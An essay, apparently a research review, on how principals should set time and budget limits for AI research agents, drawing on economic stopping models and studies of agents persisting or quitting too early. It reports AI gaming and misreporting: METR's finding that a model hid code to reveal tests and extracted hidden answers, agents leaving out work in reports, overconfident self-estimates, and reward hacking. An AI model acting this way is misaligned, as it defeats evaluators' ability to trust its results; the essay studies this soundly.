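- When the prompt set a price of 0.05 per search against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a further search was worth making only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. The small models still waited for the deadline, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of what it had found.

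Every model stopped in line with the evidence only when the harness enforced the rule by making the agent answer after five useless results in a row. With enforcement, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate, averaged over working and broken tools, rose from 50 to 60 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5, a larger model from the same company, was the only one whose stopping partly followed the evidence without any prompting.

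Instructions therefore affect stopping, and they are the best-supported of the possible causes. The two studies don't show whether standing instructions to persist are the reason commercial agents run too long, because neither compared agents with and without such instructions.

### Habits learned from human text

Language models learn from human writing, including writing by people who defend failing projects, so they might have picked up the sunk-cost effect. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's investment case to OpenAI's o4-mini. In their first study, of 2,000 trials, the model split 20 million dollars between two divisions of a company, as Staw's students had done.

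| Who chose the division at first | Amount for it after bad results | Amount for it after good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| Somebody else | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model invested the least when it had chosen a division itself and that division had then done badly, the same situation in which the students in Staw's experiment invested the most. When the model advised an executive who wanted to reinvest in a failing division, it supported him in none of 500 trials.

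Other versions of the case produced the opposite result. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99 per cent of trials, compared with 46 per cent when one had the final say and the other only advised. In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years, and whose stock options and reputation depended on it. On average it gave that division 69 per cent of the money. This study doesn't isolate the effect of past investment, because the executive would also gain personally if the division recovered. It shows that a model can play a character who wants to continue when the prompt gives that character reasons to.

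A model may also give the answer it has learned is correct, since it has probably read about Staw's study and the sunk-cost fallacy. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to account for this by running classic psychology experiments with and without naming them, and with both the textbook story and an invented one. The model gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect in any version. In another experiment, however, it went along with a group's obviously wrong answer 83 per cent of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it didn't.

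Bose mentions a study by Pagliaro of eight other models that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects. But *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which language models advised continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though abandoning them had a higher expected value.

Advice about an imaginary company may be a poor guide to what an agent does in its own work. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested behaviour instead. Agents had to answer questions about fictional people and organisations by searching a small set of documents. Some started with a record of ten searches along a trail that led nowhere. Others started with ten unrelated searches of about the same total length, or with an empty record. All had twelve tool calls left, so the earlier searches didn't count against their limit.

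Eight of the nine models compared were less likely to find the productive trail after the dead end than after the unrelated searches. The difference was between 4 and 17 percentage points for seven of them and 63.5 points for the eighth, Qwen3-Next. That model found the productive trail every time with an empty record, 87 per cent of the time after unrelated searches and 23.5 per cent after the dead end.

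Xiao and Yu then described the same dead-end searches either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant, and detected no difference in persistence for any model. Self-justification, Staw's favoured explanation for people, would predict more persistence with one's own work. The agents may have persisted simply because a language model continues the text in front of it, and after ten searches along one trail, an eleventh is the natural continuation. However, Xiao and Yu wrote those searches into the record rather than having the agents do them. When early results steered agents into a dead end but the agents did the searching themselves, most of those that reached an unmanipulated search switched trails.

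These experiments show that past work on a dead end can keep an agent working on it. They give little support to the idea that agents continue because they have inherited the human reluctance to waste an investment.

### Too favourable a view of their own progress

Like an optimistic manager, an agent that overestimates its chances may continue because it sincerely expects to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) studies a model's estimates of the probability that an agent built on the same model will complete a task. The model may see only the task, part of the work, or the finished repair when it makes an estimate, and its estimates tend to be too high.

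However, overconfidence does not explain the search agents' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues asked the smaller models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, while Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered at once, yet both kept searching. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering, but it answered at 32 of them. A principal who corrected these agents' beliefs would not have changed their behaviour much.

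An agent that judges its progress too favourably can also stop early, believing the task is finished. The unchecked early exits in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* fit this, as does a result from one of Liu and colleagues' simulated businesses, which runs social media campaigns. Agents ran a script successfully and passed its output on, but the next stage sometimes rejected it because it broke a business rule. The rejection rate rose from 3.4 per cent on the smallest tasks to 16.5 per cent on the largest. An agent that assumes a result is correct because the script ran without errors will sometimes stop before the task is done.

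Agents' reports are also least complete about the agents' own progress. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra grade 3,149 requests for help that agents filed when stuck. More than 99 per cent described the obstacle fully, but 36 per cent left out part of what the agent had already done or checked.

There is direct evidence of overconfidence. It is reasonable to infer from these cases that overconfidence plays a role in early stopping, but doubtful that it plays one in continuing too long, at least for the small models that Zhang and colleagues questioned.

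### Who gains from longer runs

A company that charges by the amount of computing earns more when its agents run longer, much as Bergemann and Hege's entrepreneur benefits from further rounds whether or not the project succeeds. This commercial motive could affect how long agents run only through the other causes, which are the training, the instructions and the harness. A company that charges a fixed subscription has the opposite incentive, since each extra step costs it money and brings in no extra revenue.

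None of the experiments here tests for such a motive, so the commercial explanation is only a supposition. One could test it by comparing the same model's default settings under the two kinds of pricing, or by checking whether a company changed its agents' limits when it changed its prices.

Some runs continue because of software faults, regardless of the model's preferences. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit, in which an agent's output keeps triggering further calls. They confirmed only 68 faults, in 47 projects. A fixed limit on steps would end these loops, but someone who saw only the bill could mistake such a fault for persistence.

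### A test with a known right answer

In most of these studies, an agent counts as having continued too long if it keeps going after it has enough evidence or has repeatedly gotten useless results. This standard is reasonable when a task is plainly impossible. When a task may still succeed, the right time to stop depends on the chance of success and the downside of continuing, which few tests specify.

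A clean test would give the agent tasks built with known odds. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the entrepreneur and the investor, that half of the tasks are impossible, each attempt at a possible one succeeds with probability 0.2, an attempt costs 1 and a success is worth 25. The right choice is then to stop after seven failures on a task. The average profit per task would be as follows.

| Failures before the agent stops | Average profit per task |
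|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 3.3 |
| 20 | −0.1 |

An agent that stops after three failures earns almost the same as one that stops after twelve. The score alone would show that an agent made a mistake, but not whether it stopped too early or too late, so the test has to record when it stopped. The test also has to tell the agent the odds and the cost. Otherwise an agent may keep going longer only because it started out more hopeful, like the optimistic agents in Guo's model.

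The next tests should change one thing at a time. If the cost per attempt doubled to 2, the right number of failures before stopping would fall to two, so an agent that weighs costs should stop sooner. If the record showed a different amount of earlier spending but the same evidence about the task, a rational agent's decision should not change. Running the same tasks with and without an instruction to persist would measure the instruction's effect. The wording should not resemble a textbook case, given Bose's result about naming the experiment.

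Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They adapted a game in which players fill nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. Each turn offers a different amount of each animal, and a player who switches to another animal loses what is already in the net. They could compute how much a switch was worth at any moment. They ran each model 40 times and measured how large the advantage of switching had to be before the model was as likely to switch as to stay, which would be zero for a perfect player.

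| Player | Advantage needed before switching | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.7 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.7 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched only once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30, which is too few switches to calculate a figure. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, switched too readily. The other models stayed with their first choice too long, as people did, but only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more than people. The original human data were public, so a model may have seen them in training.

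The game differs from a project that may never succeed. Every net can eventually be filled, so the player doesn't have to work out from failures whether the goal is possible. The game measures reluctance to give up progress for a better offer.

Zhang and colleagues controlled when the search tool failed and whether it recovered. A tool that failed from the start either recovered after at most three failures or never did, so someone who knew the design would have been almost sure after a fourth useless result that the tool would not recover. The agents didn't know this, so trying a little longer was not in itself an error.

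*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) describes models that improve a piece of code over up to ten rounds. The researchers first measured how each model's solutions changed from round to round, then computed the best stopping rule for a given cost per round. On 50 new problems, this rule did better than an earlier rule and every fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models and all four ways of valuing the result. The rule is applied from outside the model, so the model never decides when to stop. If the researchers had also let the models choose, they could have measured how much earlier or later than the best rule each one stopped.

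None of these studies combines known odds, a stated cost, a task that may be impossible and an agent that decides for itself when to stop. In the puzzles and repairs, agents often fail to act on evidence that a task is hopeless, and in the long office tasks they often submit unfinished work. Neither set of results gives an agent's cutoff belief, the point at which it is pessimistic enough to stop. A principal would need that to apply Guo's formula for how much longer the agent wants to continue than she does.

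## Setting a limit for an AI research project

A principal doesn't need to know her AI agent's cutoff belief to set a limit on its work. She only needs her own, which she can calculate from four estimates:

- the chance that the idea is sound, judging by how often similar ideas have worked
- how often the agent would produce a result if the idea were sound
- what a result would be worth to her
- what a day's work costs, including the computing and the time people spend checking it

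### A worked limit

Suppose an AI research agent is looking for a cheaper way to train a model. The project ends when it finds one, which would be worth 50,000 dollars. If the idea is sound, the agent succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a day, or after ten days on average, and if it is unsound, the agent never succeeds. Each day of work costs 1,000 dollars, and the principal thinks the idea has a 50% chance of being sound. The example leaves out discounting, which matters little over a few weeks.

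Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015), in *Contests for Experimentation*, use the same stopping rule as in their model of hidden effort: a day is worth paying for as long as its expected gain covers its cost. With c for the daily cost and v for the value of a result, the cutoff belief is

p* = c / (λv) = 1,000 / (0.1 × 50,000) = 0.2

A belief of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. Starting from even odds, the belief falls to 0.2 after ln(4)/0.1 = 13.9 days without a result, so the principal should set a limit of about 14 days.

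Now suppose the agent acts as if a day cost only 200 dollars, perhaps because its training put little weight on computing time. Its cutoff belief is 0.04, and it would stop after 31.8 days. Here are the principal's expected results under different limits.

| Limit | Chance of a result | Expected spending | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 25% | $6,000 | $6,600 |
| 14 days | 38% | $10,800 | $8,100 |
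| 21 days | 44% | $14,900 | $7,100 |
| 32 days | 48% | $20,800 | $3,200 |
| 60 days | 50% | $35,000 | −$10,000 |

Setting the limit a week too long or too short costs the person delegating the project less than a fifth of the profit, while letting the agent decide when to stop costs her three fifths. Only one in six of the projects still running at day 14 would succeed by day 32.

Like Guo's limit, this one counts days of work, not calendar days. In the contests that Halac and colleagues study, several contestants test the same idea, and belief in it falls as their combined effort grows without success. Two copies of an agent working in parallel would therefore use up the 14 days in a week, if their attempts are independent.

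### When the estimates are wrong

The next table changes one estimate at a time. The agent still counts only 200 dollars a day and ignores the cost of checking.

| | Principal's cutoff belief | Principal's limit | Agent would stop after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.20 | 13.9 days | 31.8 days |
| Success rate is 0.05 a day | 0.40 | 8.1 days | 48.8 days |
| Success rate is 0.2 a day | 0.10 | 11.0 days | 19.5 days |
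| Checking costs $500 a day | 0.30 | 8.5 days | 31.8 days |
| Checking costs $5,000 per claim, and all claims are true | 0.22 | 12.5 days | 31.8 days |
| The same, plus a false claim every five days | 0.44 | 2.2 days | 31.8 days |

The limit would be shorter if the true success rate were either half or twice the estimate. Similarly, in the earlier example, the most able and least able of the three agents should both stop before the middle one. With this prior, value and cost, no success rate would justify waiting longer than 14 days.

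If the true rate is 0.05, the project is hardly worth running. Its expected profit is about 900 dollars with the right limit of 8 days and about 550 dollars with the original limit of 14. But the agent would want to continue for 49 days, and the principal would then lose about 10,700 dollars on average. A mistake about the rate therefore does her much more harm if she lets the agent decide when to stop than if she keeps to her limit.

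The prior has a larger effect on the limit. The limit is 5.4 days if she thinks the idea has a 30 per cent chance of being sound, and 22.3 days if she thinks the chance is 70 per cent. It is therefore worth spending some time assessing the idea before starting the agent, for example by looking up earlier attempts.

### The cost of checking

False claims shorten the limit much more than true ones. If every claim is true, the principal pays for at most one check, because a true claim ends the project. A false claim every five days adds 1,000 dollars a day in checking costs and leaves an expected profit below 300 dollars, so the project is barely worth starting. The principal can reduce this cost by requiring claims to pass a cheap automatic test before a person checks them, or by limiting the number of claims the agent can make.

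Reviewers can also run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked the engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

| | Early 2025 or before the rise | April 2026 |
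|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total changes, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target, but people examined less of the code. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developers. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain.

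The company did not assign AI use at random, so part of the rise in output may have had other causes. He and colleagues prefer an estimate of about 1.5 times, not 2, for the effect on an individual developer's output. They also consider the company, which put no cap on AI spending, an unusually favourable case.

A principal with many AI projects should include the reviewer's time in the daily cost, even if she pays the reviewer a fixed salary, because an hour spent on one project's claims delays the others. She should also pause an agent while a claim is waiting for review. If the claim is true and the agent runs for another week, she spends 7,000 dollars on a search that is already over.

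Estimates of computing costs can also go out of date quickly. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while each developer's output rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The tool's cost per change therefore rose more than tenfold.

### What should earn an extension

In the worked example, the agent can't earn more time because the only possible success is the final result. In a longer project, the principal can name an intermediate result that extends the limit. As with Guo's sliding deadline, the extension should depend on how much more likely a sound idea is to produce that result than an unsound one.

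Suppose she chooses a small pilot experiment that 60 per cent of sound ideas and 20 per cent of unsound ones pass. A pass triples the odds that the idea is sound, so it should extend the limit by ln(3)/0.1 = 11 days. A failure halves the odds, so it should shorten the limit by 6.9 days.

If the agent may repeat the pilot up to five times and report only a pass, 99 per cent of sound ideas and 67 per cent of unsound ones will pass. A reported pass is then worth only 3.9 days. The principal should therefore choose the test before work starts and count every attempt. The principal should give no credit for the number of experiments or the length of the reports, since an agent can run many experiments and write long reports on a hopeless idea.

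Someone other than the agent has to confirm the result. *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, does this for its collection of unsolved mathematical problems. A program checks the solution, and a mathematician then has to confirm it before Epoch AI adds it to the headline score.

Many research results have no such program, and an AI reviewer is the obvious cheap substitute. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The study found that 82 per cent of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46 per cent of its specific criticisms. AI reviewers also repeated one another's criticisms far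 more often than human reviewers did, so three of them are less useful than three independent reviewers.

These results suggest letting AI reviewers refuse extensions but having people grant them. An AI reviewer's objection is usually correct, so it can save an expert from reading a poor result. Its approval is weaker evidence, because it may have missed problems an expert would notice.

### Using the agent's own estimate

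The agent has usually seen more of the project than anyone else, so its estimate of the chance of success is useful. But *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* found that some agents that succeed 22 per cent of the time predict a 77 per cent chance of success. Those agents were predicting whether they would finish a task, not whether an idea was sound, but the gap gives a sense of how large the error can be. In the worked example, raising the prior from 0.22 to 0.77 would raise the limit from 1.2 days to 26.

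The principal can correct for the agent's overconfidence if she keeps a record of its ratings and how the ideas turned out. If ideas it rated at about 77 per cent have been sound 22 per cent of the time, she should treat that rating as 22 per cent. The record helps her choose between projects only if the agent gives better ideas higher ratings, rather than rating everything at 77 per cent.

In the same study, the estimates agents made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews of finished work did, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Asking agents to look for bugs gave the estimates closest to their actual success rates.

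An estimate of success made during the run should cover the whole project, because an agent can carry out every step correctly on an idea that will never work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to state the chance that the task will eventually succeed, whereas earlier work focused on whether the current step was correct.

The principal can also estimate the chance of success from the agent's behaviour. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple separate model on signals from an agent's entire run, and it made better predictions than strong alternatives on eight benchmarks. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) proposes rationing laboratory measurements in a similar way. A scheduler estimates each agent's success rate from earlier tests and current results, then gives full quotas first to the agents above a preset threshold.

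In Guo's model, an agent never gains by claiming to be less hopeful than it is, so a low estimate is more credible than a high one. The principal could end a project before the limit if the agent reports a low estimate, but extend the limit only for confirmed results. Because AI agents also abandon work that they could finish, before stopping she might ask a fresh copy of the agent whether anything is still worth trying.

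### A limit of 300 dollars per problem

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI models in *FrontierMath Erdős* on 68 unsolved conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof.

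Of the five models, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved one for 218 dollars in 15 hours and another for 247 dollars in 16 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), every other attempt ran out of budget.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with the same model, with larger budgets and different set-ups.

| | Benchmark run | All attempts together |
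|---|---|---|
| Conjectures solved | 2 | 5 |
| Cost of computing | about $20,000 | over $220,000 |
| Average cost per solution | about $10,000 | over $44,000 |

The model solved the two original conjectures in all ten attempts and never spent more than 271 dollars on a solution. For the other three, the cheapest solutions cost 363, 405 and 617 dollars, and about half or more of the attempts failed. Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after 172 completed attempts. The first 300 dollars was enough to identify the easiest problems, and further spending produced much less. A principal who valued a solution at 30,000 dollars would have been right to pay for the benchmark run, but not for all the attempts that followed.

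The extra attempts weren't systematic, so they can't show what the best limit would have been, but a pricing mistake in the benchmark run gives a hint. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of a cheaper model, and attempts that appeared to cost 300 dollars really cost 545 to 572. With the larger budget, Astra also solved a third conjecture for 405 dollars, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the official score. Raising the limit by about 250 dollars therefore produced one more solution and added roughly 17,000 dollars in computing costs. That is well above the average of 10,000 dollars for each of the first two solutions, though a single solution is little to go on.

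Because of the mistake, the agent's budget tool also showed about 160 dollars spent when the real figure was 300, and the agent may have paced its work accordingly. A hard limit is otherwise simple to build. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, each service checks the remaining budget before it does any work and records the cost afterwards. When the money runs out, the agent can't start anything that costs money, and any training run in progress stops.

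Automatic checking shifts some of the work from people to the agent. According to Epoch AI's announcement, an earlier 18-page OpenAI proof took 1.2 million lines to write out in Lean because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. An agent may therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money while formalising it.

Failure at the limit also doesn't mean that AI can't solve the problem. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. A better model has a higher success rate, so a principal who stopped a project should recalculate when one is released.

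### Limits on open-ended research

Most research questions don't have an answer that a program can check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked an author of each paper to grade the agent's work. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, 3,000 dollars to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. They did the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

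The limits had little to do with the failure, since neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the rest of the project on a paper arguing that no solution existed. A rule required 48 hours of exploration before writing, but a helper agent could waive it if it judged the exploration sufficient. A principal who wants a minimum amount of exploration shouldn't let the agent decide when it has done enough.

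Kirgis and colleagues gave both agents another 24 hours, although the agents' own reviews still recommended rejection. One agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed, and the other finished with a paper that its own reviewer still rated a weak reject. The researchers doubt that several more weeks would have helped. They added the day to find out the best the agents could do, but a principal who wanted a return on her money would have had no reason to grant it.

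The same limit can also be too tight for another agent. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the questions, it spent the 3,000 dollars in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Separate budgets for exploration, the main experiments and writing would avoid this. *PrimeScientist* (2026) instead uses a fixed rule to choose the next research plan, and reports better results when that rule adjusted the amount of exploration to the remaining budget.

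The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. Kirgis and colleagues think this may have encouraged the paper claiming that no solution existed. A principal who wants an agent to stop at the right time should accept a short report of failure as a proper way to finish.

Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because checking the results took experts days. If an expert's day costs 1,000 dollars, three days of grading cost as much as an agent's whole budget for model use, and more than twice what either Opus agent spent. AI reviews identified many of the flaws the experts found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But one outside AI reviewer was more lenient, and both agents cited its favourable view in their final reports. The principal should choose the reviewer in advance so the agent can't pick the most favourable review.

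This study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

### Stopping the weakest runs early

Machine-learning researchers have long faced a similar problem when they train many versions of a model and don't have enough computing power to finish them all. A common solution is successive halving, which gives every version a small, equal share of the computing power, drops the worse half, and repeats until one is left. Karnin and colleagues introduced the method in 2013, and *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applied it to training runs.

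Suppose there are 16 versions and enough money for 64 hours of computing. The four rounds cost 16 hours each.

| Round | Versions still running | Hours for each in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |

The winner gets 15 hours of training, compared with 4 if all 16 versions had received equal shares. Because the method only compares the versions with one another, it doesn't require a prior, a success rate or the value of a result, but it also always leaves a winner, even if every version is worthless. A principal therefore also needs a cutoff like the one in the worked example.

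The 2024 survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* warns that successive halving works well only if the early ranking resembles the final one. Otherwise it discards versions that start slowly but would have finished best. *Hyperband* (2016) reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, starting with many versions and short trials in some runs and with fewer versions and longer trials in others.

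Two later papers extend the method. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) starts from beliefs about which settings are likely to do well, and can end a round before using that round's full budget. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) adapts successive halving to choose between software agents on a fixed dollar budget when some test tasks cost more than others.

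Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (*Fork-and-Flush*, 2026) use early elimination within a single research project. They found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often stopped improving at very different scores, and that each run tended to keep refining its early ideas. On one task, eight runs ended with scores between 68 and 100. In their method, four copies of the agent each start with about 6 per cent of the budget. The best one continues alone until a third of the budget is gone, when four new copies take over its files but not its conversation history. The process repeats at two thirds.

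The method therefore uses more than half of its budget on copies that it discards, but it still did better on average than one long run on 12 of 13 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs with a quarter of the budget each. In a comparison on 11 tasks, starting new copies and clearing the history together scored 0.71, compared with 0.57 for new copies alone and 0.55 for clearing the history alone.

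These results suggest that a principal should spend part of her 14 days on fresh starts, because a long run without a result may mean only that the agent is stuck on a poor approach. Each start still has to be long enough to make progress, since some of the Erdős solutions took more than 20 hours of work. The principal also needs a cheap way to compare the copies. Cai and colleagues' tasks all had automatic scores. If an expert had to judge the copies, as experts judged the papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, checking four copies at each of three points would take twelve reviews, which could easily cost more than the computing.

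## Where the models fail to describe AI research agents

The 14-day limit in the worked example assumes that a reported result is genuine, that the idea under test stays the same, and that the principal can judge what she sees. The economic models behind it also assume a single agent who wants something she can offer him. Any of these assumptions can fail with an AI research agent. Some failures only move the limit by a few days, but others leave the belief or the payment in the formula without a meaning.

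### Successes that may not be genuine

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures models by their 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a horizon of ten hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and METR's estimate depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

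| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and there were already few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) counted only 31 of its 228 tasks as ones that would take a person eight hours or more.

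A principal who counts an AI agent's successes has the same problem, which Guo's model leaves out. If she accepts a fake final result, she ends the project with nothing.

*The importance of being honest* (Klein, 2016) models an agent who can idle for a private benefit, test a hypothesis honestly, or fake successes. Honest testing produces successes at rate λ₁ if the hypothesis is true and none if it is false. Faking produces them at a known rate λ₀ either way. The principal sees when each success arrives but can't tell whether it is genuine, and she wants only the first genuine one.

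If faking is at least as fast as honest work on a true hypothesis, no payment scheme can keep the agent honest. Suppose honest work on a true hypothesis succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a day, the agent thinks the hypothesis has a 0.5 chance of being true, and he can fake successes at a rate of 0.2 a day. If he spends a quarter of his time faking, he is as likely to produce a success as if he worked honestly, and he can idle for the rest. He can adjust that share over time so that his successes follow the same pattern as an honest agent's. Any scheme then pays him as much as it would pay an honest agent, and he also enjoys the idle time.

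If honest work is faster than faking when the hypothesis is true, the principal can keep the agent honest by paying only for later successes. Suppose the agent can fake successes at a rate of 0.05 a day and his belief in the hypothesis has fallen to 0.2. With a bonus of 100 for the first success, he would expect to earn 5 a day by faking and only 2 a day by honest work. The principal could instead pay nothing for the first success and offer a prize for three more soon afterwards, worth 100 to an agent who knows the hypothesis is true.

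After an honest first success, the agent knows the hypothesis is true, so the prize is worth 100 to him. After a faked one, he still gives the hypothesis only a 0.2 chance of being true, and the prize is worth 20 to him if he then works honestly. Continuing to fake is worth only 12.5, because he needs three more successes and fakes them at half the speed of honest work on a true hypothesis. Before the first success, honest work therefore earns him 2 a day and faking earns him 1.

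Klein proves that this kind of scheme costs the principal no more than if faking were impossible. The principal still stops the project too early, because the agent can put off work in the hope of a later reward. In the worked example, if the agent could take the 1,000 dollars a day for himself, Klein's formula would give a limit of 5.8 days instead of 13.9. The principal would stop at the efficient time if she could hire a succession of agents for a very short time each, with each one seeing how much work the previous ones had done, because an agent who is about to leave gains nothing by waiting. Such a succession would be much cheaper to arrange with fresh copies of an AI agent than with people.

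Klein presents his result as an exploration of what is possible in theory. It holds only if the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can make very large payments for very rare events, and faking takes the agent as much effort as honest work. An AI agent that finds the answer in a hidden file may need minutes for a task that would take hours of honest work. Klein finds that payments can't induce honest work in that case, so the principal has to make faking slower or harder, for example by keeping the answers on another machine.

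Part of the idea works even if the agent isn't paid. A principal can require that a new training method also succeed on several fresh tests she chose. If a fake method passes each test half as often as a genuine one, it will pass three in a row one-eighth as often.

### Projects that have no finish

In the models, the belief is the probability that one particular project is good, but an open-ended researcher can change the project. An AI agent asked for a cheaper way to train models might report one that works only for one small model on one set of data. The narrower question is easier, but its answer is worth less. If the answer is worth 8,000 dollars instead of 50,000 and everything else stays the same, the cutoff belief is 1,000/(0.1 × 8,000) = 1.25. A probability can't exceed 1, so the work isn't worth a single day even if the agent is certain to succeed eventually.

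The principal can prevent this by writing down the question before the work starts and judging each result by how much it helps answer that question. She has a harder time when the agent drops one idea and starts another. Each new idea seems to bring a new belief, and if she starts again from even odds every time, she will never stop.

Her experience with the abandoned ideas is evidence about how often the agent's ideas are sound. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be one whose ideas are sound half the time or one whose ideas are sound one time in twenty. It spends five days on each idea before moving on. An idea then succeeds with probability 20 per cent if the agent is the first type and 2 per cent if it is the second.

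| Ideas that have failed so far | Probability that the agent has good ideas | Expected value of trying another | Expected cost of trying another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | $5,400 | $4,700 |
| 1 | 0.45 | $5,000 | $4,700 |
| 2 | 0.40 | $4,500 | $4,800 |

The principal should stop after two failed ideas, or ten days. If she treated every idea as a new project with even odds, she would expect each one to be worth $9,800 and would always pay for another.

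The cutoff formula still works if the principal applies it to the agent's supply of ideas instead of to a single idea. *Our distrust is very expensive* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2019) models the relationship this way. The uncertain option is the agent himself, whose type determines how quickly he receives useful information, and the principal repeatedly decides whether to keep experimenting with him. For simplicity, the table assumes that ideas are unrelated and that the agent can't return to one it has dropped. Real research branches overlap, so their failures are harder to count.

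### What does the work of a contract

Most of the models with payments don't apply to AI agents, which have no use for money. An AI agent can't pay an entry fee, and it doesn't earn an information rent. Guo's model fits better because it rules out payments and assumes only that the agent has a stable tendency to continue too long.

Even that tendency may change when the developer trains a new version of the model, and a limit designed around the old version's bias would then be out of date. But in the running example, a flat limit set without regard to the agent did almost as well as the best one, so a principal who doesn't know how biased the next version will be can use a flat limit.

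A human agent's contract sets his rewards as well as limiting how long he works. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare it to the reward function a developer uses to train an AI system. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every circumstance or describe it in terms an enforcer could check. Developers have the same problem with rewards. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it scored highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race.

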